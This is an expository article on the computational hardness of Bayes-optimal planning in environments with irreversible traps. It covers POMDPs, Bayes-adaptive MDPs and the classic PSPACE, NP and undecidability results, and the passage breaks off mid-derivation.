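# Computational hardness of Bayesian planning when some mistakes cannot be undone

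## What are Bayesian planning and irreversible mistakes?

Bayesian planning is the problem of choosing actions in an environment whose rules the agent does not fully know, starting from a prior, which is a probability distribution over what the rules might be. Each action earns some reward and gives the agent evidence about which rules hold. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it balances the two as well as possible, on average over the prior. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, trace the earliest formulation to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. Control engineers worked on the same balance in the early 1960s under the name of dual control.

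Finding a Bayes-optimal policy requires no experiments, but it can take an enormous amount of computation. The problem looks worst when some mistakes are permanent. An agent that can always recover can learn by trying things, but one performing surgery or controlling a spaceship (both examples from Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*) may get only one attempt. It has to work out beforehand which evidence to collect and which actions to avoid until it has that evidence.

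### Models, policies and beliefs

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set $S$ of states and a finite set $A$ of actions. On each step, the agent sees the current state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s')$ between 0 and 1 for that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and, if there is a deadline, the time left.

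The horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts. It can be a fixed number $H$, or the problem can run forever with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that the discounted sum equals the expected total reward of an agent whose run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ on each step. So $\gamma=0.99$ describes an agent with a hundred steps to live on average. Raw discounted sums grow as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and a factor of $1-\gamma$ corrects for that:

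$$V=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

This normalised value lies between 0 and 1, and an agent that earns 1 on every step has value 1 whatever $\gamma$ is.

If the agent knows $P$ and has $H$ steps, it can plan by working backwards from the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest expected immediate reward. On each earlier step, the best action maximises the expected sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state, which the agent has already computed. This method, dynamic programming, takes roughly $H\,|S|^2|A|$ arithmetic operations.

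In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) the agent cannot see the state. It gets an observation $o$ instead, with a probability $O(o\mid s',a)$ that depends on the action and the state reached. What the agent can do is keep a belief $b$, a probability for each state given everything seen so far, and revise it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

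The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor $O$ weights that probability by how well the state fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four cells. The agent can recognise only the third cell, which is the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, but the agent stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. If the agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4, moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of those cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, and the agent can be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end.

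The belief contains everything in the history that bears on future decisions, so a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs. This is conceptually useful, but Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) note in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that it brings no computational advantage. The beliefs form a continuum, so we can no longer use dynamic programming over a short table of states.

### An unknown environment as a hidden fact

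In a Bayes-adaptive MDP the agent sees the state perfectly well but does not know the transition probabilities. Take the prior to be explicit, meaning a written list of $m$ candidate MDPs, the hypotheses, with probabilities $w_1,\dots,w_m$. The hypotheses share their states, actions and rewards. A single draw from the prior fixes the true one at the start, and it never changes. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, it updates each probability to

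$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,P_i(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

A hypothesis under which the observed move was impossible drops out for good. Arumugam and Singh, who work with finite lists of this kind, use the term "hyperstate" for the pair of state and belief. The best achievable value from a hyperstate satisfies

$$V^*(s,w)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\Big(\sum_i w_iP_i(s'\mid s,a)\Big)\big[(1-\gamma)\,r(s')+\gamma V^*(s',w')\big].$$

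The equation uses the updated belief $w'$, so the value of an action already includes the value of what the agent will learn from it. The agent needs no separate bonus for exploring.

This problem is a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(i,s)$ of true hypothesis and visible state, and whose observation is $s$. Under action $a$, the environment moves from $(i,s)$ to $(i,s')$ with probability $P_i(s'\mid s,a)$, so $i$ never changes. With $m$ hypotheses and $|S|$ visible states, the POMDP has $m|S|$ states, and $i$ is the only part the agent cannot see. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the same construction as treating the unknown parameters as unobservable states. Planning takes a lot of computation because the agent's belief depends on the whole history. With two actions and five states, there can be ten billion different histories after ten steps, and in the worst case they lead to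 a great many different beliefs.

### Two buttons

An agent must press one of two buttons, A or B. Under hypothesis X, A leads to Heaven and B leads to Hell; under hypothesis Y, the reverse is true. The agent receives a reward of 1 on every step in Heaven and 0 on every step in Hell, and it can never leave either. The prior gives each hypothesis probability 1/2, and the agent has no way to learn which is true before it chooses.

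Suppose the agent presses A with probability $q$ and B otherwise. Its value is $q$ under X and $1-q$ under Y, so on average

$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12 .$$

Waiting $n$ steps first only multiplies this by $\gamma^n$, so the Bayes-optimal value is 1/2, which the agent achieves by pressing either button at once. An agent that knows the true hypothesis gets 1. The Bayesian regret, which is the expected shortfall against that informed agent, is therefore at least 1/2 for every policy and every discount factor. Kosoy uses a nearly identical example, a pair of mirror-image environments, to show that no algorithm can avoid this problem by learning. The shortfall is at least $1-q$ in one environment and at least $q$ in the other, so in one of them the agent loses at least half the available reward on every step, however long it runs.

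None of that regret comes from a lack of computing power. Write $V^{\text{inf}}$ for the informed agent's expected value and $V^\pi$ for the value of the policy in use. Then

$$V^{\text{inf}}-V^\pi=(V^{\text{inf}}-V^*)+(V^*-V^\pi).$$

The gap between $V^{\text{inf}}$ and $V^*$ is the value lost by not knowing the true model. It is never negative, and it is zero when, for example, the prior contains only the true model, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes. Better planning can shrink only the gap between $V^*$ and $V^\pi$. With two buttons and no way to test them, all of the regret comes from not knowing the true model.

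Now add a third action, a safe but slow test. It takes $k$ steps, pays nothing, and then shows which button is good. An agent that tests and then presses correctly has value $\gamma^k$, so testing is best when

$$\gamma^k>\tfrac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k<\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the test is worth taking if it lasts at most 6 steps, and at $\gamma=0.99$ if it lasts at most 68. A lopsided prior lowers this limit. If X has probability 0.9, pressing A immediately is worth 0.9, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the longest worthwhile test falls from 68 steps to 10. The regret of testing, $1-\gamma^k$, goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the regret of pressing without testing does not.

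In *Monte Carlo POMDPs*, Thrun tested a planning algorithm on a spatial version of this problem. The agent starts in one corner of a map. "Heaven" is in one of two other corners, with "hell" opposite, and a "priest" in the fourth corner can tell the agent which is which. The best route visits the priest first and takes about 25 steps. As Thrun notes, a successful planner has to look 25 steps ahead, because the detour brings no reward until the agent reaches heaven.

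Tests can also be noisy. In a standard exercise that appears in MIT's *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023), a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of −45. After one roar from the left, opening the right door still has a negative expected reward, $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$. A second roar from the left raises this to about 6.7, and a third to about 9.4. If the agent does not discount future rewards and can listen indefinitely, its best rule is to listen until it has heard three more roars from one side than the other, then open the door on the other side. This rule has an expected total reward of about 5.2, including the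 listening penalties, compared with about 4 for stopping at a lead of two.

### When is an action a trap?

Under hypothesis X, pressing B does permanent damage, while taking the test merely costs time. Kosoy separates the two by letting $\gamma$ approach 1. For a hypothesis $M$, let $V_M(s,\gamma)$ be the best normalised value from state $s$, and let $Q_M(s,a,\gamma)$ be the best value if the agent must take action $a$ first. In a finite MDP both have limits, $V_M^0(s)$ and $Q_M^0(s,a)$. Action $a$ is a trap in state $s$ when

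$$Q_M^0(s,a)<V_M^0(s).$$

At the panel under hypothesis X, $V^0=1$ and $Q^0(B)=0$, so B is a trap. For the test, $\gamma^k$ tends to 1, so no value is lost in the limit. The same is true of any mistake the agent can undo, meaning that it can return to the earlier state with certainty while the true hypothesis stays the same. The return may take many steps, but a finite delay doesn't reduce the value in the limit.

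The definition does not always match ordinary usage. An action at the panel with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to Hell, and otherwise to Heaven, counts as a trap because it reduces the long-run value by a millionth. But a catastrophe that the agent cannot avoid does not make any action a trap, since all actions are then equally bad in the long run.

At a fixed discount factor $\gamma$, the difference between recoverable and irreversible mistakes is a matter of degree. Suppose an agent that was earning 1 per step makes a mistake and needs $d$ steps without reward to recover. It loses $1-\gamma^d$ of normalised value. With $\gamma=0.99$, it loses about 0.10 if recovery takes 10 steps, 0.63 if it takes 100, and more than 0.9999 if it takes 1,000, which is almost as bad as never recovering. A trap is then an action that loses more than some chosen share of the value. Kosoy bounds the loss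 from a non-fatal error by roughly $(1-\gamma)\,\mathfrak{t}$, where $\mathfrak{t}$ measures how fast the optimal value changes with the discount factor. This bound guarantees a small loss only when the effective lifetime $1/(1-\gamma)$ is long compared with $\mathfrak{t}$.

Whether an action is a trap also depends on how we divide the uncertainty between the prior and the environment. Suppose we replace X and Y with a single hypothesis Z, in which the environment flips a fair coin when the agent presses a button, so that each button leads to Heaven with probability 1/2. The agent's prospects are the same as before, and its best value is still 1/2. But $V^0$, $Q^0(A)$ and $Q^0(B)$ are now all 1/2, so there is no trap. The regret is zero because even an agent that knows Z is true can do no better.

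Changing the description can also create traps. If the test is available again and the coin is flipped when the agent either completes the test or presses a button, then under Z the agent can secure a long-run value of 1 by testing, while pressing either button untested is worth 1/2. Both buttons are now traps, whereas under X or Y alone only one of them is. The Bayes-optimal value is the larger of 1/2 and $\gamma^k$ under either description, because it depends only on how likely each sequence of events is given the agent's actions. Since regret and traps depend on the description, the Bayes-optimal value is a more stable standard for judging a planner.

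### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory works mostly with yes-or-no questions. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) puts planning in that form as the value problem, which is to decide whether a given model has a policy whose value is at least a given number $B$. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether one can choose true or false for each variable so that a given logical formula comes out true. Such a choice may be hard to find but is easy to check. PSPACE contains the questions that some algorithm answers with a polynomial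 amount of memory, however long it takes. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers expect all three to differ, but nobody has proved that any two of them do.

Planning problems appear at each of these levels. The value problem for ordinary MDPs is in P. If an agent receives no informative observations, its plan is a list of $H$ actions, which is a short certificate, so the problem is in NP. A POMDP policy may need a separate action for each of exponentially many histories, so writing it down can take exponential time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

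Hardness proofs use reductions. A reduction to a planning problem is a polynomial-time method for converting each instance of a problem already known to be hard, such as satisfiability, into a planning instance with the same answer. A fast planner would then yield a fast solver for satisfiability. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, but many of its instances may still be easy because NP-hardness concerns the worst case.

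An agent may accept a policy that is good but not optimal. Two common measures of how good it is are the approximation ratio, $V^\pi/V^*$, and the additive error, $V^*-V^\pi$. In the two-button problem with a quick test, $V^*$ is close to 1, and pressing blindly has a ratio and an additive error both close to 1/2. The two measures can differ greatly when $V^*$ is small. If $V^*=0.001$, a policy that earns nothing has an additive error of only 0.001 but a ratio of 0. With normalised values, a ratio of $\alpha$ guarantees an additive error of at most $1-\alpha$, but a small additive error guarantees a good ratio only if $V^*$ is not itself small. Ratios also make sense only when rewards cannot be negative. In the tiger problem, dividing −45 by 5.2 does not give a useful measure, and adding a constant to all the rewards would change the ratio.

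What counts as "fast" depends on how the input is written. Bovy and colleagues follow the usual convention of writing the probabilities and rewards as tables of fractions in binary and the horizon in unary. A horizon of $H$ then takes up $H$ symbols, so a planner may spend time polynomial in $H$. In discounted problems, $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays a similar role. With an explicit prior, the input contains $m$ transition tables of $|S|^2|A|$ entries each, so polynomial time means polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

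This allowance is generous, because twenty unknown yes-or-no facts about the environment already make about a million hypotheses, and the planner may take time polynomial in the million rather than in the twenty. The forum post *Computational complexity of RL with traps* therefore calls planning that meets this standard feasible "in the weak sense", useful in practice only for a small number of small MDPs. Posterior sampling, a simple method, meets the standard when there are no traps and comes close to the Bayes-optimal value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But planning with traps is NP-hard even by this standard, and even when every hypothesis is deterministic.

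## How hard is planning when the state is hidden?

The Bayes-adaptive problem is a POMDP in which only the identity of the true hypothesis is hidden. In a general POMDP, the hidden part can also change from step to step. Between 1987 and 2001, complexity theorists worked out how hard general POMDPs are for an agent that knows all the transition and observation probabilities but not the current state. Their results do not automatically apply to the Bayes-adaptive problem, because a special case can be easier than the general problem. How much of each result applies depends on what is hidden from the agent in the proof and whether the agent gets a second attempt.

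### From a formula to a planning problem

The hardness proof in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* starts from a quantified Boolean formula, such as

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\,\forall x_4\cdots\ \phi(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of $m$ clauses that must all be true, and a clause such as $(x_1\vee\neg x_2\vee x_4)$ is true if at least one of its parts is. The formula describes a game in which a player chooses values for the existential variables (∃) and an opponent chooses values for the universal ones (∀), in the order written. The whole formula is true if the player can make $\phi$ true whatever the opponent does. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

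Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis turn the formula into a POMDP that runs as follows:

1. The environment draws one of the $m$ clauses at random, each with probability $1/m$. The agent never sees which.
2. The variables come up in order. The agent chooses the value of each existential variable. For each universal variable the environment flips a fair coin, and the agent sees the result.
3. The hidden state keeps track of the clause and of whether any value so far has made it true. The agent sees neither.
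4. After the last variable, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is not.

(The original version charges a cost for failure and asks whether some policy has an expected cost of zero, which comes to the same thing.)

The agent sees the list of values so far, and a policy specifies the next value for every such list, so a policy is exactly a strategy for the player in the game. If the formula is true, a winning strategy makes every clause true for every sequence of coin flips, so it earns 1 with certainty. If the formula is false, every strategy has some sequence of coin flips that leaves at least one clause false. That sequence has positive probability, and so does the draw of that clause, so every policy has a value below 1. An algorithm that decides whether the best value is at least 1 would therefore decide whether the formula is true.

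Because the clause is hidden, the agent has to try to satisfy all the clauses together. If it knew the clause, it could usually make that one true and ignore the others. The environment tracks only that one clause, so it does not have to store the values. It needs a number of states proportional to $mn$, whereas storing all $n$ values would take $2^n$.

The order of the quantifiers can change the best value the agent can achieve. For example, the clauses $(x_1\vee x_2)$ and $(\neg x_1\vee\neg x_2)$ are both true exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. Under the prefix $\forall x_1\exists x_2$, the agent sees the coin for $x_1$, sets $x_2$ to the opposite value and earns 1. Under $\exists x_1\forall x_2$, it has to set $x_1$ before it sees the coin for $x_2$. The coin matches its choice with probability $\tfrac12$, which makes exactly one clause false, and the environment drew that clause in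 half of those cases. The best value is therefore $1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$.

The agent cannot retry anything, because each variable comes up once, the clause stays the same throughout, and the run ends after the last variable.

Finite-horizon planning is also no harder than PSPACE. An algorithm can search the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory. This takes little space but exponential time. Most practical exact methods also take exponential time in the worst case as the numbers of states and observations grow, according to *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026).

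If we remove the universal variables, the agent has nothing to observe and the formula becomes an ordinary satisfiability problem. This is essentially why planning without observations is NP-complete.

### Why the 1987 proof allows small errors

The proof separates a value of exactly 1 from a value below 1, and the difference can be minute. If the formula has $u$ universal variables and is false, the argument above guarantees only that

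$$V^*\le 1-\frac{1}{m\,2^{u}}.$$

With 50 clauses and 20 universal variables, the guaranteed gap is about one part in 52 million. Some false formulas do have exponentially small gaps. For example, a single clause containing only $u$ universal variables is false only when all $u$ coins come up false, so its POMDP has value $1-2^{-u}$. A planner with an additive error of 0.001 could not tell such a formula from a true one, so the reduction gives no reason to think that a planner of that accuracy must be slow. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) notes that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the 1987 result shows hardness only for exponentially small additive error.

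The restriction on rewards is essential because scaling the rewards can otherwise make any fixed additive error negligible. If an algorithm guarantees an additive error of 5 on every POMDP, however large the rewards, we can multiply all the rewards by 1,000, run the algorithm, and divide the answer by 1,000, which leaves an error of 0.005. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use this scaling to prove that, with non-negative rewards of unlimited size, a fast algorithm with some fixed additive error exists exactly when fast algorithms exist for every approximation ratio below 1. An additive guarantee is therefore weaker than a guarantee of every ratio below 1 only when the total reward is capped.

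### Reaching constant error

When the agent observes nothing, repetition is enough to widen the gap. Lusena and colleagues chain together $m^2$ rounds of the game for an ordinary satisfiability formula. In every round, the environment draws a fresh clause and the agent sets all the variables. If the clause is true, the next round begins. If it is false, the agent goes to a state that it can never leave and that pays nothing. The only reward, of 1, comes after the last round. When some assignment satisfies all the clauses, the agent can repeat it and earn 1. When none does, it survives each round with probability at most $1-1/m$, so its value is at most

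$$\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^{m^2}\le e^{-m}.$$

For 10 clauses, that means 100 rounds and a value of at most 0.00003. A planner with any fixed approximation ratio above zero could distinguish the two cases once $m$ is large enough. Burago, De Rougemont and Slissenko had already shown in *On the complexity of partially observed Markov decision processes* (1996) that even a very weak approximation is NP-hard without observations. In the chain of rounds, the agent cannot retry a failed clause, because one failure permanently ends its chance of success.

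The same method does not work directly for quantified formulas, because a gap of $1/(m2^u)$ would require about $m2^u$ rounds in the chain, and the reduction would take exponential time. Lusena and colleagues therefore begin with formulas that already have a wide gap. Coin flips replace the universal choices in these formulas, and the player tries to maximize the probability that $\phi$ is true. A theorem of Adi Shamir (1992) implies that, for any constant $c$, every problem in PSPACE reduces to formulas of this kind in which the best probability is either above $1-2^{-c}$ or below $2^{-c}$.

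Checking one random clause would waste this gap, because an assignment that makes $\phi$ false may still satisfy all the clauses but one. The environment has to check the whole formula, but it doesn't have enough states to remember the whole assignment. The solution is to make the agent do the remembering and to spot-check it. One round goes like this:

1. The environment secretly picks one variable and one value for it, out of the $2n$ possible pairs.
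2. All the variables receive values in order, from the agent or from coin flips, and the agent sees them all. If the watched variable receives a value other than the secret one, the round ends without reward. This happens exactly half the time.
3. Otherwise the environment goes through $\phi$ clause by clause, and the agent has to give the value of each variable again as it comes up. If its answers make $\phi$ true, it earns 2.
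4. If the agent changes its answer for the watched variable, it goes to a "penalty box", where it earns nothing in this round or any later one.

An agent that answers consistently earns, on average, exactly the probability that $\phi$ comes out true. (The reward is 2 to make up for the half of the rounds that end early.) The difficulty is that an agent may be able to make a false formula pass by changing its answer for a single well-chosen variable, and it is caught only if that variable is the watched one. In a single round, cheating this way can earn as much as $1-1/n$, nearly the same as honest play on a good formula.

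The proof deals with this by running $k$ rounds, with a new secret pair in each. Each time the agent cheats, it has at least a $1/(2n)$ chance of landing in the penalty box, so it can cheat only about $2n$ times on average before it loses all future reward. Lusena and colleagues show by induction on $k$ that if the best probability is below $2^{-c}$, no policy has a value above $k\,2^{-c}+2n$. If the best probability is above $1-2^{-c}$, honest play earns more than $k(1-2^{-c})$. With $n=50$, $c=7$ and $k=10{,}000$, the value is either more than 9,920 or less than 179. Dividing all rewards by $2k$ puts the total between 0 and 1 and makes these values about 0.496 and less than 0.01, so even an estimate with an additive error of 0.2 would be enough to tell which case holds.

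No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best value to within any fixed ratio unless P equals PSPACE. When rewards cannot be negative, deciding whether the best value is above zero is comparatively easy, because it only requires checking whether some path leads to a reward.

The environment picks a new variable to watch in each of the thousands of rounds, so nothing the agent learns in one round helps it in the next. The argument also depends on the penalty being permanent. If the environment let a cheating agent back in at the start of the next round, the agent could cheat in every round and earn close to 1 each time, and the gap would disappear.

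Golowich and colleagues jointly credit Littman (1994), Burago and colleagues, and Lusena and colleagues with showing that planning is PSPACE-hard even when constant error is allowed. This slightly overstates the earlier two results. Littman proves NP-hardness for agents without memory, and Burago and colleagues prove it for agents without observations. Burago and colleagues also show that polynomial-time approximation is possible if at most a fixed number of states share each observation, an early case of informative observations making planning easier.

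### Simpler kinds of policy

A planner might settle for a simpler policy. A memoryless (or stationary) policy depends only on the current observation. A time-dependent policy also uses the current step number, and a history-dependent policy can use every observation so far. The table gives the results that Lusena and colleagues collect. "Fixed ratio" means a guarantee of some constant fraction of the best value that a policy of the same kind can reach.

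| What the agent sees | Kind of policy | Horizon | Guarantee sought | Polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the state | Memoryless | Finite | Fixed ratio | Not unless P = NP |
| Part of the state | Memoryless | Finite | At least the average over all such policies | Not unless P = NP |
| Part of the state | Time-dependent | Finite | Fixed ratio | Not unless P = NP |
| Part of the state | History-dependent | Finite | Fixed ratio | Not unless P = PSPACE |
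| Part of the state | Memoryless | Infinite | Fixed ratio | Not unless P = NP |
| Part of the state | Time-dependent | Infinite, average reward | Fixed ratio | No algorithm of any speed |
| Nothing | Time-dependent | Finite | Fixed ratio | Not unless P = NP |
| Whole state | Memoryless | Finite | Fixed additive error | Yes, but the problem is P-hard |
| Whole state, compact model | Memoryless | Finite | Fixed additive error | No (EXP-hard) |

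When the agent sees the whole state, dynamic programming works, and "P-hard" only suggests that parallel computers would not speed it up much. A compact model describes the state by a list of variables and gives a rule for how each one changes, so $n$ yes-or-no variables represent $2^n$ states. Planning with such a model is hard even when nothing is hidden, because the input is so much shorter than the list of states. The EXP-hardness in that row rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption, since P is known to be smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

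The results for memoryless policies are less relevant to Bayesian planning than they look, because the proof depends on the agent having no memory. The agent goes through a formula clause by clause, seeing only the name of the current variable and choosing a value for it. If that value makes the clause true, the agent moves to the next clause; otherwise it tries the next variable in the same clause, and reaches a dead end if none are left. Since the agent can't remember where it is in the formula, it must give $x_3$ the same value wherever $x_3$ appears, so it reaches the final reward only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Every policy earns either 0 or 1, so even an above-average policy is hard to find.

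But this environment is deterministic and starts from a known state, so an agent that could count its steps would always know which clause it was in. It could answer differently for each clause and collect the reward every time, even if the formula had no satisfying assignment. The difficulty comes entirely from forgetting, which a Bayesian agent does not do. In this environment, an agent may try another variable in the same clause, but it can never return to a clause after failing it.

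Policies with a fixed amount of memory lie between these extremes. Some problems need very little memory. Lusena and colleagues mention a maze, a common test problem, that an agent can solve optimally with one bit. Finding the best policy with a given number of memory states is still NP-hard, but it is no longer PSPACE-hard, because such a policy is short enough to write down and check.

### Writing the policy down

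The PSPACE result above concerns the best value, not the policy, because a table with an action for each of exponentially many histories would be too long for any polynomial-time algorithm to print. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, hold that it matters little whether a good plan exists if writing it down takes exponential space, so they consider only plans of polynomial size.

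A large table might still have a short description. The best rule in the tiger problem, for example, covers infinitely many histories but fits into one sentence. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis give a reason to doubt that a short description always exists. Suppose that every POMDP had an optimal policy with a short description, from which a fast program could work out the right action for any history. A quantified formula would then be true exactly when there is a short description such that, for all coin flips and all clauses, the policy it describes makes the clause true. That statement has one "there is" and one "for all", however many times the original formula alternates between them. PSPACE would then equal $\Sigma_2^P$, a class one level above NP, which most researchers think very unlikely. Unlimited computing time in advance would not help, because the results would still have to fit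 into a short description.

The argument covers only policies that never fail. Golowich and colleagues extend it to near-optimal policies by replacing the check of all coin flips with a statistical one. To prove that a POMDP has a high value, someone can provide the description of a good policy, which a sceptic then simulates a polynomial number of times, averaging the rewards. Because the construction of Lusena and colleagues leaves a gap between high and low values, the average will almost certainly be high if the value is high, and no description can make it look high if the value is low. If near-optimal policies always had short descriptions, every question in PSPACE would therefore have a short proof that a randomised algorithm could check.

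Their theorem covers descriptions longer than polynomial, up to $2^{(\log n)^c}$ symbols for a POMDP of size $n$ and any constant $c$. If every POMDP with rewards between 0 and 1 had a near-optimal policy with a description of that length, the exponential hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes, defined like $\Sigma_2^P$ and the classes above it but with exponential time instead of polynomial time. Few researchers expect it to collapse. The theorem applies only to the worst case. Golowich and colleagues prove that near-optimal policies do have descriptions of roughly this length when observations are informative enough.

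Working out a good action at each step, instead of writing down a whole policy, does not avoid the problem. A polynomial-time rule that takes the model and the history and returns the next action is itself a policy with a short description, namely the model. If the rule were near-optimal, one could simulate it to estimate the best value and so solve every problem in PSPACE with a fast randomised algorithm.

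### Planning with no deadline

With a finite horizon, an algorithm can always find the best policy by trying everything, given enough time. Without a deadline even this can fail. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They proved the same for the question of whether an infinite-horizon POMDP has a good enough policy, under four objectives:

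- discounted total reward
- undiscounted total reward
- average reward per step
- avoiding certain states.

The proof builds on probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states, reads a string of symbols, and moves between states with probabilities that depend on the current state and symbol. If we treat the symbols as actions, the automaton is an MDP whose agent observes nothing, and a string is a plan. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any string leads to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold, and it is undecidable. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, shows that even for one fixed automaton with 11 states, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting distribution. Planning can therefore be undecidable even when the model is known in advance and only the initial belief varies.

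The undecidability comes from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable. In a construction that goes back to Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, the agent's actions must spell out a complete run of the program, again and again. The environment has too little memory to count, so it can only check the run statistically. To compare the lengths of two blocks of symbols, for example, it flips one coin for each symbol. The chance that all the coins for a block come up heads depends only on the block's length, so over many repetitions the two blocks produce all-heads results equally often only if they are equally long. If the program halts, some plan passes the checks with high probability. If it never halts, no complete run exists, and every plan probably fails. The plan's length cannot be capped in advance, because a program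 may run for any length of time before it stops.

The agent repeats its run many times, but each run uses new coin flips, so here too it gets no second attempt at the same hidden fact. It also observes nothing, so it could not learn from a second attempt.

The construction also rules out approximating the best average reward. Lusena and colleagues explain that, for any small $\delta$, the planning problem can be built so that this reward is at least $1-\delta$ if the program halts and at most $\delta$ if it does not, so even a rough estimate would solve the halting problem. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, by Fijalkow, gives a simplified proof of the underlying gap for automata.

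Madani and colleagues state that their results extend to approximation, but this cannot include discounted reward. With normalised values, everything after the first $T$ steps is worth at most $\gamma^T$. An algorithm can therefore ignore what happens after step $T$, solve the finite problem that remains, and get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value as long as

$$T\ge\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

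For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 459 steps are enough. The long-run average has no such cut-off, because any finite number of early steps contributes nothing to it. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a contraction property. Under discounting, each round of dynamic programming shrinks the remaining error by a factor of $\gamma$, but under average reward the error need not shrink at all.

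An algorithm can compute the discounted value to any accuracy, but none can decide in every case whether it exceeds a given threshold, because the value may equal the threshold exactly. An algorithm that keeps refining its estimate will eventually detect any difference between the two, but it will run forever if there is none. An agent that needs only a nearly optimal policy never has to determine whether they are equal, so undecidability is not a practical obstacle to discounted planning.

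The amount of computation is still a problem. With 2 actions and 2 observations, a tree of 459 steps has $4^{459}$ branches, or about $10^{276}$. If $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ stay fixed while the POMDP grows, this method technically takes polynomial time, because the number of branches is the number of actions times the number of observations, raised to the power 459. The hardness results apply again if the effective lifetime $1/(1-\gamma)$ can grow with the rest of the input. The agent can then play through all the rounds of the game, which makes approximating its value PSPACE-hard.

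## Is planning easier when the only unknown is a fixed fact?

A fixed unknown does not make planning easier when there is a deadline and transitions are random. Finding the best expected value in a Bayes-adaptive MDP is then PSPACE-complete, as it is in a general POMDP. Planning is easier if every hypothesis is deterministic, and a fixed unknown also helps when there is no deadline.

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, a hypothesis the agent has ruled out stays ruled out, whereas in a general POMDP the agent may know the state now and lose track of it a few steps later. Researchers study Bayes-adaptive MDPs under several names, including multi-environment, multi-model, latent and hidden-goal MDPs, and do not always ask the same question about them.

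### How many beliefs can the agent reach?

*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives an example with three hypotheses. The agent can ask two questions, and the answer to each is either "switch", which moves the agent to another state, or "stay", which leaves it where it is. Under hypothesis 1 both answers are "switch", under hypothesis 2 they are "stay" and "switch", and under hypothesis 3 both are "stay". The agent reaches its goal by naming the true hypothesis.

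Suppose the three hypotheses are equally likely. The first question leaves either {1} or {2, 3}, and the second leaves either {1, 2} or {3}. However many questions the agent asks, it can hold only six different beliefs. With $m$ deterministic hypotheses there are at most $2^m-1$ beliefs, one for each non-empty set of hypotheses not yet ruled out, and a single run passes through at most $m$ of them.

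Now suppose that each answer is correct only 80% of the time. Let $d_1$ be the number of "switch" answers to the first question minus the number of "stay" answers, and define $d_2$ in the same way for the second. Bayes' rule gives

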